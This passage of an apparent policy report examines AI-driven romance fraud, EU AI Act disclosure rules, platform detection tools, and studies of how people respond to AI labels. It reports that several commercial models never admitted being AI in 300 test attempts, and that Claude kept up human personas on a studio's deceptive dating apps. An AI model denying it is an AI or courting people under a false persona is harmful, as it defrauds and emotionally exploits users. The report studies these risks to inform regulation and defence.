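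Anyone who uses a deepfake professionally must disclose it by the time the other person first sees it, in a way that person can notice without special tools. In a scam compound, this duty falls on the syndicate, because the guidelines don't treat employees acting under an organisation's instructions and control as separate deployers. A captive forced to appear on camera has an even stronger case for not being treated as a separate deployer.

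Article 50 therefore covers a few minutes of video in Case A but not the weeks of text around it. This makes some sense as protection, because the call is what reassures a doubtful target. But a syndicate that stages the call to prove its character is real won't label the video as AI-generated.

The maker of the face-swapping tool also has a duty, since the Commission lists face replacement as an example of a change that requires marking. The guidelines allow an exemption for live content that nobody records, but only if marking isn't feasible and the people exposed to it know that it is artificial. A toolmaker couldn't use the exemption for calls in which only the person using the swapped face knows that it is artificial.

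Ordinary daters are also exempt from labelling deepfakes, even those they post on social media. The man whose dating photo, apparently AI-generated, shows him tiling a bathroom in a suit doesn't have to label it, but the company behind the image generator has to mark it. Removing a passer-by from the background of a photo usually doesn't make it a deepfake, because the Commission considers such edits too minor to affect whether people take the picture as authentic.

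### Deception that the Act bans outright

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some uses of AI altogether, and labelling doesn't make them lawful. One of these bans concerns manipulation. In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies when:

1. an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
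2. the aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. the person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made;
4. this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A persona that courts someone for six weeks and steers them towards a fake trading platform seems to meet all four conditions. Since likely harm is enough, an authority wouldn't have to wait for the victim to pay.

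The ban also doesn't require the AI to interact "directly" with the victim, so it may cover Case A, which the notice duty doesn't. A defence lawyer would argue that the worker deceived the victim and the model only supplied the words. An authority could answer that a model instructed to write as an invented woman in love is using a deceptive technique, regardless of who sends the messages. The question is open, but the authority's reading fits the text reasonably well.

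Case C is harder because of the fourth condition, significant harm. Losing $40 on message credits doesn't meet it, but spending thousands might, as might becoming seriously ill while a persona kept the conversation going. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Loneliness isn't listed, although a lawyer could argue that a recent widower's isolation is a social situation.

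In Cases A and B, these bans would cover only conduct that is already criminal fraud. The bans add most against suppliers, because they also apply to putting a system on the market. The Telegram bot whose operators marketed it to romance scammers would be a plausible target if they offered it in the EU.

The Digital Omnibus added two more bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains. One covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, and would apply to a fraudster who fabricates nude pictures of a target for blackmail. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

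Older consumer law fits Case C better than Article 5 does. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to mislead customers about the main characteristics of a service, much as the FTC's rule on deception does in the United States. The Commission notes that a service's reliance on AI may be an essential characteristic that the seller must disclose before the customer signs up. A company that sells conversations with software presented as "members" would have trouble arguing that its use of AI was a minor detail.

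### The four cases under the Act

| | A: compound worker | B: fraud group on a dating app | C: company's own app | D: ordinary dater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of chatting with an AI | No, a worker relays the text | Yes, from the group | Yes, from the company, for the personas | Only if the assistant chats by itself, and then from its maker |
| Machine-readable marks in messages | For drafts and heavy rewrites, not translations | Yes | Yes | For drafts and heavy rewrites, not translations |
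| Visible label on generated faces | Yes, from the syndicate | Yes, from the group | Yes, from the company | No, personal use |
| Ban on harmful deception | Arguable | Probably | Only if the harm is significant | No |

On paper this is much wider than California's bot law.

### What dating apps and social networks owe

The mainstream dating app in Case B has no duty under Article 50 as long as it only carries messages that others have created. The Commission "strongly encouraged" such platforms to preserve AI marks and help people detect AI content, but they don't have to. If a dating app adds its own chatbot, it becomes the provider of that chatbot and must give users the same notice as any other provider.

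The platforms' binding duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Companies that host users' content must process reports of illegal content, including profiles set up for fraud. The decision depends on whether the content is illegal, not on whether the profile has an AI label.

The DSA imposes more duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks their services create and take measures against them. One measure it lists is prominent marking of images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. This covers content made with any tool, including Photoshop, but it doesn't mention text.

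For romance fraud, these duties help mostly at the Hook. They bind the big social networks, where many fraudsters find their targets, but many dating apps are far below the threshold. The guidelines discuss the risks mainly in terms of elections and disinformation, so platforms may not give romance fraud high priority. The DSA's platform rules also concern material that a service spreads to the public, and by the Line the conversation has usually moved to private messages.

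Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, starting from the risk assessment that the DSA already requires of the platform. If a celebrity chatbot inside a large social network insisted it was the real celebrity, the Commission would handle the case rather than a national authority.

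### Operators outside the EU

The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that put an AI system on the EU market, and to non-EU providers and deployers whose system's output people use in the EU. Under the guidelines, a non-EU provider isn't bound merely because of incidental or unauthorised use in the EU, and a non-EU deployer is bound only if it foresees that its content will be used there.

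A fraud group that courts a woman in Lyon in French cannot plausibly claim that it did not expect her to be in France. The studio behind the dating apps has a slightly better argument that the Act does not apply to it, since its customers were mainly American. But if it offered the apps for download in EU countries, it put them on the EU market, even if few people there installed them.

Jurisdiction doesn't let an authority inspect an office in Poipet or collect a fine there. The authority first has to identify the operator, which was also the problem with the studio, and then needs something in Europe to act on. A dating app has more of these points of contact, such as an app store listing and a way of taking payments, than a fraud group does. Authorities can order a company to withdraw an AI system from the market, which could hurt a business that depends on new customers more than a fine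 would.

The fines are quite small for many operators. The maximum for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is *higher*, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is *lower*. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €30 million, while one with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €120,000.

That cap is a weak deterrent against the businesses most likely to hide bots. Only a fine of more than $5 million would deter the company imagined earlier, which gained $250,000 from hidden bots and had a one in twenty chance of getting caught. Three per cent of turnover reaches $5 million only at a turnover of about $167 million, far more than a small company has. The cap protects honest start-ups from being ruined by a badly placed label, but it also protects small companies that deceive their customers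 on purpose. Consumer law and fraud law would have to supply the rest of the penalty.

### Who enforces the rules, and the first months

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, under a system the EU designed for product safety. The Commission's AI Office handles AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, as well as AI inside very large platforms. A single romance fraud could therefore involve several authorities. The AI Office would check whether OpenAI marks the messages ChatGPT drafts as AI-generated, while a national authority would deal with the fraud group and the maker of any face-swapping tool it used.

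Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they have lost nothing. Complaining is much easier than suing, especially for someone who has spent €40 on credits, but it won't get the money back. The authorities can also investigate on their own initiative.

AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, has already published a guide for providers, *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, which sets out the notice duty. Complaints about romance fraud will take time to arrive. At the 95-day average reported by the bank TSB, a courtship that began on 2 August, the day the notice duty took effect, would have ended around 5 November. The marking duty for existing systems took effect only days ago.

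But an authority doesn't have to wait for victims. Its staff could open accounts on dating apps that operate in Europe, chat with the members, and ask the companies for records of which accounts are automated. That would work against a company with an office and a reputation to protect, but it would do little about a fraud group's personas on another company's app, because that company may not know which accounts belong to the group.

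## How platforms, AI developers and banks try to catch hidden bots

The companies that could detect a fraud group's personas each see only part of the fraud. The dating platform sees the account and the first few days of messages. The model's developer sees text but usually doesn't know who receives it. The bank sees a customer sending money, often months later.

### Checking faces

Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, began rolling out an account check called Face Check on Tinder in the United States in October 2025. According to Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025), a new member records a short video selfie. Software then checks whether a living person is in front of the camera, whether the face matches the profile photos, and whether it appears on other accounts. Members who pass get a badge.

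Match Group said that Face Check, together with other safety measures, cut users' exposure to "potential bad actors" by more than 60 per cent and reports of them by more than 40 per cent. The company later told congressional investigators that US trials had cut interactions with scam accounts by 70 per cent (Greig, 2026, *Congressional probe faults Match Group*). Hinge reported a smaller drop of 20 to 30 per cent, according to DatingNews.

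These are all the company's own figures, and they count different things (profile views, complaints and interactions). Match Group's "bad actors" also include spammers. A spam account that sends everyone the same link is much easier to catch than a patient fraudster, so a drop in spam could explain most of a 60 per cent fall.

The congressional investigators, from the Joint Economic Committee, also objected to Match Group grouping scammers with spam. They found that nearly 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors matched with legitimate users on Tinder and Hinge in the first nine months of 2025. They also concluded from internal documents that Tinder had not updated its software for detecting such accounts in years, a conclusion that a Match Group official called "false and misleading". A researcher at an AI safety firm told the committee's staff that Tinder would need to retrain its detection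 models at least monthly. Fraudsters change their profiles when the old ones stop working, so a model that isn't retrained may miss newer fakes.

Profile views for the median scammer on Tinder rose by more than 700 per cent between May 2024 and December 2025. This seems to contradict the company's figures, but both could be true. If Tinder deletes the crude accounts that hardly anyone sees, the remaining ones are more convincing and the median rises, even if total views of scammers fall. The way Tinder chooses which profiles to show may also explain the rise, since the committee found that Match Group knew the app was more likely to show users a profile if it belonged to a bad actor.

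Bumble introduced a tool called Deception Detector in early 2024. Bumble says the software looks for patterns typical of fake profiles, and human moderators review the cases that need a closer look. It also says that in its own tests, the tool helped to automatically block 95 per cent of the accounts identified as spam or scams. That figure leaves out any scammers Bumble failed to identify, so it doesn't show what share of all scammers the tool catches.

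User reports of fake accounts on Bumble fell by 45 per cent within two months, according to the OECD's *Bumble Deploys AI 'Deception Detector' to Reduce Fake Profiles and Scams* (2024). User reports are a more independent measure, but users report only the fakes they recognise. Neither company's figures separate accounts run by a language model from the rest.

Bumble also compares profiles with photos it asks users to supply. Partnership on AI's *How Bumble is preventing malicious AI-generated dating profiles* says that generative AI has made this kind of check harder. Bumble could not simply ban synthetic images, because it wanted to let real members use AI creatively.

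### A real face and someone else's words

A face check shows that a living person with that face was at the camera, but not who writes the messages afterwards. An ordinary dater (Case D) can pass honestly and then have an AI assistant write every message. The check doesn't help at all in Case C, because the company that owns the app would be checking its own fake members.

In Case A, the compound can put a worker in front of the camera, but the worker's face has to match the profile, which makes stolen photographs of a model harder to use. Face-swapping software, which compounds already use on video calls, might get around this, though a good liveness check looks for it. The compound can also buy an older account to avoid a check that applies to new members. An account that fails a check isn't always removed. GASA's *How Match Group is Strengthening Safety Measures to Protect Users From Scams*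 says that Match Group may flag the account for review or restrict some of its features.

Face checks are most effective against the fraud group in Case B, whose personas have no real faces to scan. If each face can verify only one account, a group that wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 people.

Proof of personhood takes this idea further with a credential showing that exactly one living person holds an account, ideally without revealing who that person is. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues one after scanning a person's irises. A dating app that required such a credential could cap the number of personas a group runs, even if nobody could tell the personas' messages from a human's.

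The cap works only if the credentials are expensive to rent or steal. Compounds have been paying $70 to $100 for a profile set up with someone else's identity documents. In the earlier example of a fraud group that courts 1,000 people and takes $2,000 from ten of them, each target brings in $20 on average. A $100 account pays for itself after five targets, and the group loses money if the dating app bans it sooner. If the ban comes after fifty targets, the account has cost only a tenth of what those targets brought in. How well personhood checks work therefore depends heavily on how quickly the app bans fraudulent accounts that pass them.

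Stricter checks could also make a compound's captives, whose faces and passports the bosses control, more valuable to them.

Face checks put honest users' privacy at risk. Match Group says it deletes the video selfie shortly after review, but it keeps an encrypted map of the face to check new photos and find duplicate accounts. It describes the map as non-reversible, meaning nobody should be able to rebuild the face from it. Even so, a leak of this data would be worse than a leaked password, because people can't change their faces and the record would link them to a dating app. Hackers have already published the details of Ashley Madison's members. Someone who hasn't told their family they are gay, for instance, has good reason to refuse a face check, and an app that requires one from everyone excludes them.

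### Warnings that follow the victim

Most courtships soon move off dating apps, which can then no longer monitor them. The fraudster who courted Jason, the invented engineer, asked to move from the social network to WhatsApp after five days. If the platform had banned the fraudster a week later, a real target would probably not have noticed, because the conversation had already moved.

A new US law, the Romance Scam Prevention Act, addresses this gap by requiring online dating services to warn anyone who has communicated with an account that the service later bans for fraud. President Trump signed it on 20 October 2026, according to Shiel (2026), *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*.

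The House Energy and Commerce Committee's report *Romance Scam Prevention Act* (2025) describes a fraud ban as one that a company imposes because it judges there is a significant risk that the member will try to get money from others by fraud. The warning goes to members who received a message from the banned account. The version of the bill that the committee considered in 2025 required a clear and conspicuous notice by email or text message within 24 hours of the ban, although companies could delay it in some circumstances. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the duty.

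This law requires nothing of the fraudster and works the same way whether a model, a captive or both wrote the messages, so it covers Cases A and B as long as the chat began on a dating app. A single ban can also protect many people. If a platform bans the account of a worker who is courting a hundred targets, all hundred should hear about it, including those who have already moved to WhatsApp.

The warnings depend on somebody detecting the fraudster first, so they come too late if a persona convinces everyone until the money is gone. The law also gives companies a reason to avoid or delay fraud bans, because each one now means telling customers that the app introduced them to a criminal. A company could ban the account as spam instead, or wait for more proof. The bill protects companies from liability for sending the notices, which should make them less afraid of being sued by someone they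 banned by mistake. It does less to protect that person, whose matches will all have been told he is probably a fraudster.

In practice, the warnings don't cover Cases C and D, because a company won't ban its own paid personas and a dater who uses software to flirt isn't trying to take anyone's money. The law is less than two months old, so there is no evidence yet on how many people it protects.

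### Filters that read one message at a time

AI companies also offer moderation tools that scan text and flag harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested whether three of these could recognise romance-baiting. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 250 synthetic dialogues. Each covered seven days of the Hook and the Line, with 30 to 50 turns a day. GPT-4.1 checked that the dialogues contained typical tactics such as flattery and hints of wealth, and three experts on these scams reviewed 40 per cent of them.

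The researchers ran every message through the filters and counted a dialogue as flagged if any message in it set a filter off. They did the same with two cruder scams and with ordinary conversations. Gressel and colleagues report these shares of dialogues flagged:

| Type of dialogue (250 each) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
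| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers judged every flag on a romance-baiting dialogue to be a false alarm, so the real detection rate was zero for all three tools. OpenAI's tool, for example, flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

OpenAI's and Google's filters predictably missed romance-baiting because they look mainly for toxic and harmful language, not fraud. They missed the tax and e-commerce scams as well. Llama Guard caught almost all the tax scams, in which the fraudster makes urgent threats, but it failed on romance-baiting because the messages are friendly and contain nothing wrong when read one at a time.

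OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues (18.8 per cent) and only one ordinary chat, but these false alarms may not help a dating app find scams. Each romance-baiting dialogue lasted a week and ran to about 280 messages, so the tool had many chances to make a mistake. The share flagged works out to roughly one false alarm in every 1,300 messages. A sincere couple who flirted as much might set the tool off just as often, and the experiment didn't include any.

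Synthetic scams may be tidier than real ones, but that is unlikely to explain a detection rate of zero, since real fraudsters are just as friendly at this stage. The bigger limitation is that these tools are meant for developers who want to keep their own products safe, and a fraud group has no reason to install one. They would help only if the model's provider or the messaging service ran them.

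### Whether a model admits to being one

Developers have generally said that their models should tell the truth when asked whether they are an AI. Gressel and colleagues tested this on three commercial models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. They reused the instructions from their WhatsApp experiment, which told the model to stay in character as a human.

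The researchers wrote five questions that an ordinary person might ask. Some asked only whether the partner was a bot or an AI, while others added that hiding it was unethical or made the person uncomfortable. The researchers put each question to each model 20 times, in separate sessions. None of the 300 attempts got a model to disclose that it was an AI.

The models never admitted to being AI in 300 attempts, so the true rate under these conditions was probably below 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, there would have been only about a one in twenty chance of seeing no admissions. But the test used a single set of instructions, and other wording might have produced more admissions. The researchers told the developers about the problem.

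The written rules for newer models are stricter. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a character. Three months later, Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled from the Chinese studio's dating apps. Anthropic did not report how many customers asked outright, so these exchanges can't be compared directly with the 300 attempts, but they suggest that the rule had not solved the problem by April 2026.

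Part of the difficulty is telling whether someone sincerely wants to know if they are talking to an AI or is asking as part of a story. Someone playing a detective in a role-play may accuse a character of being a robot and want the character to deny it, but on a dating app the question is usually sincere. A model that can't see which app it is running on has to guess from the conversation. Because a false denial does much more harm than an interrupted story, it would make sense for developers to have models admit to being AI when the context is unclear.

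Even a model that always answered honestly would not expose every use of AI. In Case A, the target's question goes to a worker, who can truthfully deny being a bot. In Case B, the group could switch to a model that lies, or have a person answer whenever a target becomes suspicious.

Gressel and colleagues suggest that users set their own tests, such as counting or spatial tasks that people still do better than language models. These tests don't require the model's cooperation, but the tasks have to change with every generation of models, and a match may not enjoy being tested. The tests also wouldn't catch human scammers, such as workers in scam compounds.

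### What AI developers can see

A developer has to look for patterns across accounts, because no single chat exposed the Chinese studio. Linked accounts look like a business when they run thousands of characters day and night, all with the same instruction to hide that they are automated.

Even so, Anthropic's description of the studio suggests that the most useful signals may have little to do with romance. Most of the accounts the studio used belonged to reseller networks in China, which Anthropic often catches through its general checks for account abuse. Anthropic banned the studio's throwaway accounts and those its employees held directly.

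Anthropic also learned things the app stores apparently had not, because the studio had used Claude to build its apps. The studio's developer documentation described a feature that switched on only during app store reviews. The studio had varied the names inside the code of more than 20 versions to defeat the checks stores use to link related apps. The apps could also send payments to outside processors through a built-in browser, which the studio could hide during a review. Anthropic passed the details to Apple and Google. In Case C, this kind of sharing may matter more than banning the model accounts, because an app store can shut the business down.

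Resellers make bans much weaker. They open accounts in bulk, often with false identities, and sell access to people the developer never sees. Anthropic reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned that group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. That was a different kind of abuse, but a fraud group could buy access from the same kind of network.

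A model's developer may not know whose customers it is serving. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic over ten days without Anthropic's permission. Those customers thought Claude's answers came from Kimi. A fraudster who had chosen Kimi to avoid American companies could have been using Claude without knowing it, while Anthropic saw only Moonshot's accounts.

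When scammers use an open-weight model, its developer can't see their requests or ban them. In a simulated romance scam where a successful run cost about 20 cents, only open-weight models got as far as asking for money. Better detection by commercial developers would push some groups towards models that no one monitors. Those groups would have to run the model themselves or rent it from a host, which is inconvenient but not much of a barrier for a business that already runs fake trading platforms.

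### Reading the whole conversation

Because single messages look harmless, Gressel and colleagues propose software that checks the whole conversation for a pattern, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of investments. The chat with Jason, which turned to bitcoin soon after moving to WhatsApp, would fit this pattern.

The dating app or social network sees only the start of the conversation, and WhatsApp's encryption prevents the company from reading the rest. Only the user's phone holds the full record, so a detector would probably have to run there.

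Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, built a tool of this type using ScamGPT-J, a model they trained to imitate fraudsters. During a chat, the model privately shows the user what a scammer would probably write next, along with a score for how much the conversation resembles a scam. The user has a concrete reason for suspicion if the partner's next message closely matches the prediction, which tends to look out of place when the partner is honest.

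The tool made people better at spotting scams, particularly fake job offers, but those most at risk were often the least willing to accept help from an AI. Romance fraud probably makes people even less willing, because accepting the tool's help means doubting someone they love.

The other obstacle is a shortage of real scam conversations to train on. Tan and colleagues trained and tested their model on 902 conversations, most of them variations that GPT-3.5 had produced from 90 examples. Those examples were written with ChatGPT and drew on real scam messages. Spokoyny and colleagues knew of no collection of real scam transcripts, public or private, and built Jason partly to create one. A detector trained on invented conversations may do well in tests but miss a fraudster who follows a different script.

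False alarms are a serious problem too, because honest chats greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. If, for example, one chat in 100 is a fraud, a detector that catches 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest chats would flag 90 frauds and 198 honest chats out of every 10,000 chats. Fewer than a third of its warnings would be right. A user who sees several false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

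Running the detector on the phone keeps the messages there, which avoids much of the loss of privacy. But the software still scans what the other person wrote, and that person may be an honest match who never agreed to it. If the tool also alerted a bank or a relative, it would protect more people, but many adults would refuse to accept that intrusion.

### Stopping the money

Since October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, whether or not a bot was involved. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected that customer's ability to protect themselves. Accounts that fraudsters use to collect money previously cost the receiving bank little, so having to pay half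 gives it a reason to look for them.

Victims got back more than four-fifths of the money lost in cases the rules covered, according to the regulator's early figures. It is less clear whether the scheme has reduced fraud. Police reports of romance fraud rose in 2025, the scheme's first full calendar year, but the chance of getting money back may have encouraged more victims to report.

Reimbursement does not address a victim's emotional harm, and it may make some customers less careful. The Payment Systems Regulator tries to limit that carelessness with a negligence exception, but the exception is hard to apply to someone who was skilfully deceived for three months.

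British banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they investigate. That is short compared with the 95-day average for romance fraud at TSB, and a fraudster who has had weeks to prepare the victim will often have supplied a story to tell the bank. Tan and colleagues cite cases in which bank employees tried and failed to talk customers out of sending money to probable fraudsters. A delay at least gives staff time to contact the customer more than once and the customer time to talk to a friend.

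Neither measure covers every case. The customer in Case C usually pays by card or through an app store, not by bank transfer. In romance-baiting, victims often transfer money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, then send it to the fake platform. The reimbursement rules don't cover transfers between a customer's own accounts, so the bank doesn't have to refund savings lost at the second step. It can still hold the first transfer if it suspects fraud, but it has much less to lose by letting it through.

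## What people do when told they are talking to an AI

The case for disclosure assumes that people will act differently once they know they are talking to an AI. Nobody seems to have published a test of this in romance fraud. In the week-long WhatsApp trial, the researchers revealed the AI only after the volunteers had decided whether to install its app. Other researchers have tested disclosure in sales calls, political arguments, money games and friendship exercises, with results ranging from a collapse in sales to no effect. The results differ partly because some participants already knew they were talking to a machine, and a notice can't do much for them.

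The friendship exercise comes closest to a courtship. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students spent about 15 minutes online answering personal questions and reading a partner's answers to the same questions. The partner was supposedly a stranger of the same gender, but the researchers had collected the answers in advance, some from real students and some from PaLM 2, an early Google model playing invented students. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was an AI, and for about half of each group this was untrue.

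Afterwards the participants rated how close they felt to their partner on a nine-point scale. Those who believed the partner was human averaged 4.17, while those who believed it was an AI averaged 3.72, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness grew during the exercise in both groups, by 1.21 points with the human label and 1.03 with the AI label. The effect of the AI label on closeness didn't clearly depend on whether the label was true.

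Based on those numbers, a label at the start of a dating chat would slow attachment by about a seventh. But the students had signed up for a friendly chat and lost little if the stranger was software, while a dater who reads the same label loses the prospect of meeting someone. The students also had to finish the questions, whereas a dater can close the chat, which may be the label's most useful effect.

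Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to compare trust with a game in which participants could transfer real money to their partner. After 15 minutes together, nearly half transferred the maximum, so the game couldn't show whether trust differed between the groups.

### Buying from a bot and cooperating with one

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. When the voice chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot, drivers' response rates fell by about 11 per cent. Making its speech more human, for example by adding interjections, raised response rates.

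An older experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), found a far larger effect. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, the chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by almost 80 per cent. Those customers were curt, and their calls were much shorter.

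The two studies measured different things, and answering a freight offer commits a driver to much less than buying commits a customer. A driver also wants the load whether a person or an AI offers it. Familiarity may matter too, because Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers who had used AI before, and people have had seven more years to get used to it.

The difference matters a lot for Case C, the company that runs AI personas on its own dating app. The company imagined earlier makes $250,000 from 25,000 customers. If an honest notice cut its sales by 80 per cent, hiding the bots would be worth $200,000. If the notice cut sales by 11 per cent, hiding them would be worth $27,500, and a modest fine might be enough to get the company to disclose them. A dating app's loss would probably be closer to 80 per cent, because its customers are paying to meet other people.

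Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing late reduced the loss of sales, which they present as good news for sellers. It also gives regulators a reason to specify in law when the notice must appear, since a company that can choose will disclose when the notice has the least effect.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players decide each round whether to cooperate or exploit the other. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that players who could exchange messages with a chatbot built on a language model cooperated with it as much as with a person, and that a single exchange was enough. The most common strategy with a person was to copy that person's last move, which punishes cheating, while the most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate whatever it did.

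Seven years earlier, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues found that disclosure clearly reduced cooperation in the same game. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds against a person or a bot, and misinformed about half of them about which it was. Bots that passed as human drew more cooperation than real humans did. Disclosure lowered cooperation with bots by about ten percentage points, and players didn't warm to a disclosed bot even after many rounds of good behaviour. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made no difference.

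Those bots followed an algorithm that only chose moves, so the ability to talk may explain why the penalty later vanished. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes the "machine penalty" as a recurrent finding but the overall evidence on cooperation as mixed. Points in a game are very different from savings, but courtship consists of conversation, and a fraudster would want a target who cooperates whatever happens.

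### Arguments from a labelled AI

The most direct test of the European notice is *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, August 2026), in which 1,500 British adults chatted briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when they saw no notice, and by 13.1 points when they saw an EU "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. For a third group, the card with the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it had to promote and the order to conceal that aim. Their views moved by 6.3 points, about half as much.

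In every group, 98 to 99 per cent of the participants knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a notice repeats what people already know, as it would for someone like Vera, who loves a customised Claude. It does not prove that a label is useless to people like the Chinese studio's customers, who had paid for apps that promised real people.

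In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. About nine in ten believed the human label and even more believed the AI label, yet the message was about equally persuasive in all the groups, moving readers by nearly ten points on average. It moved readers only about a point more with the human label than with the AI label, and that difference may be chance.

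Older readers were the exception. The AI label made the message about three points less persuasive to them than the human label did. The effect is small, but people over 60 account for well over half of the losses in the FBI's romance category.

The merit of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, but "I miss you" means nothing unless a person wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty from an AI label when messages sound more human. However, romance-baiting combines affection with financial advice, and a victim who learns that his girlfriend is software may feel humiliated but still trust its advice about bitcoin.

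*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives some support to that worry. It describes an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation. People who were shown the tactics changed their beliefs less than a control group did, and they trusted the AI's good intentions less, with ratings averaging 3.51 against 5.02. The groups differed less in their willingness to rely on its advice.

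Both experiments suggest that people resist more when they learn what the other side is trying to do. A fraudster won't tell them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a notice about purpose is only as trustworthy as whoever writes it. The information would have to come from an outsider. American dating apps must now give this kind of warning by telling members when they have banned a match for fraud, which should work better than a badge reading "AI". But the British participants who read the chatbot's instructions still moved about six points towards its view.

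### Attachment to a known AI

People who use companion chatbots know that the partner is artificial, and many become attached anyway. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in 4,432 posts by Character.AI users, about a fifth of the posts it examined. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) complained to a companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you". People who write about their chatbots online are probably more attached than most users, so these studies can't show how common attachment is.

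A randomised trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points the other way. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. The chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on participants' relationships with other people, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, as customers on a dating app have.

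California, New York and Washington require periodic reminders that a companion chatbot is not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argue against relying on these reminders. They note that users in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a person, and may confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage confiding, which deepens attachment. It could also hurt isolated people whose main comfort is the chatbot, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

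The claim that people confide more in a machine is disputed. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, people opened up more to a chatbot introduced as human, even when they suspected it was a bot, though the effect was modest. The students in the friendship exercise also wrote shorter answers to a supposed AI. The claim and these findings could both be right if people prefer to share secrets that invite judgement with a machine and everything else with a person.

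*CompanionSim* (2026) tested disclaimers more directly by having people rate simulated conversations. Raters liked the chatbot less and thought it less dependable when it mentioned being an AI, but the disclaimer was not among the behaviours that lowered emotional trust. Because the raters were judging someone else's companion, the result is weak evidence about people who have grown fond of their own over months.

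Advice on timing also conflicts. A commentary in Tech Policy Press suggests limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to do harm. For hidden bots, the conflict is smaller than it looks. A customer of the Chinese studio who learns on the first day that the persona is a bot has lost little time, while one who has spent six weeks describing an illness to it still needs to know but could take the news very badly. The evidence on distress therefore supports giving notice early, and offering some human help when notice comes late.

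### Profiles and messages that people suspect

Merely suspecting that AI had a part in a message can lower trust. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) calls this the "Replicant Effect" and cites experiments showing it in chats, email and online dating. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, even among people who already suspected it.

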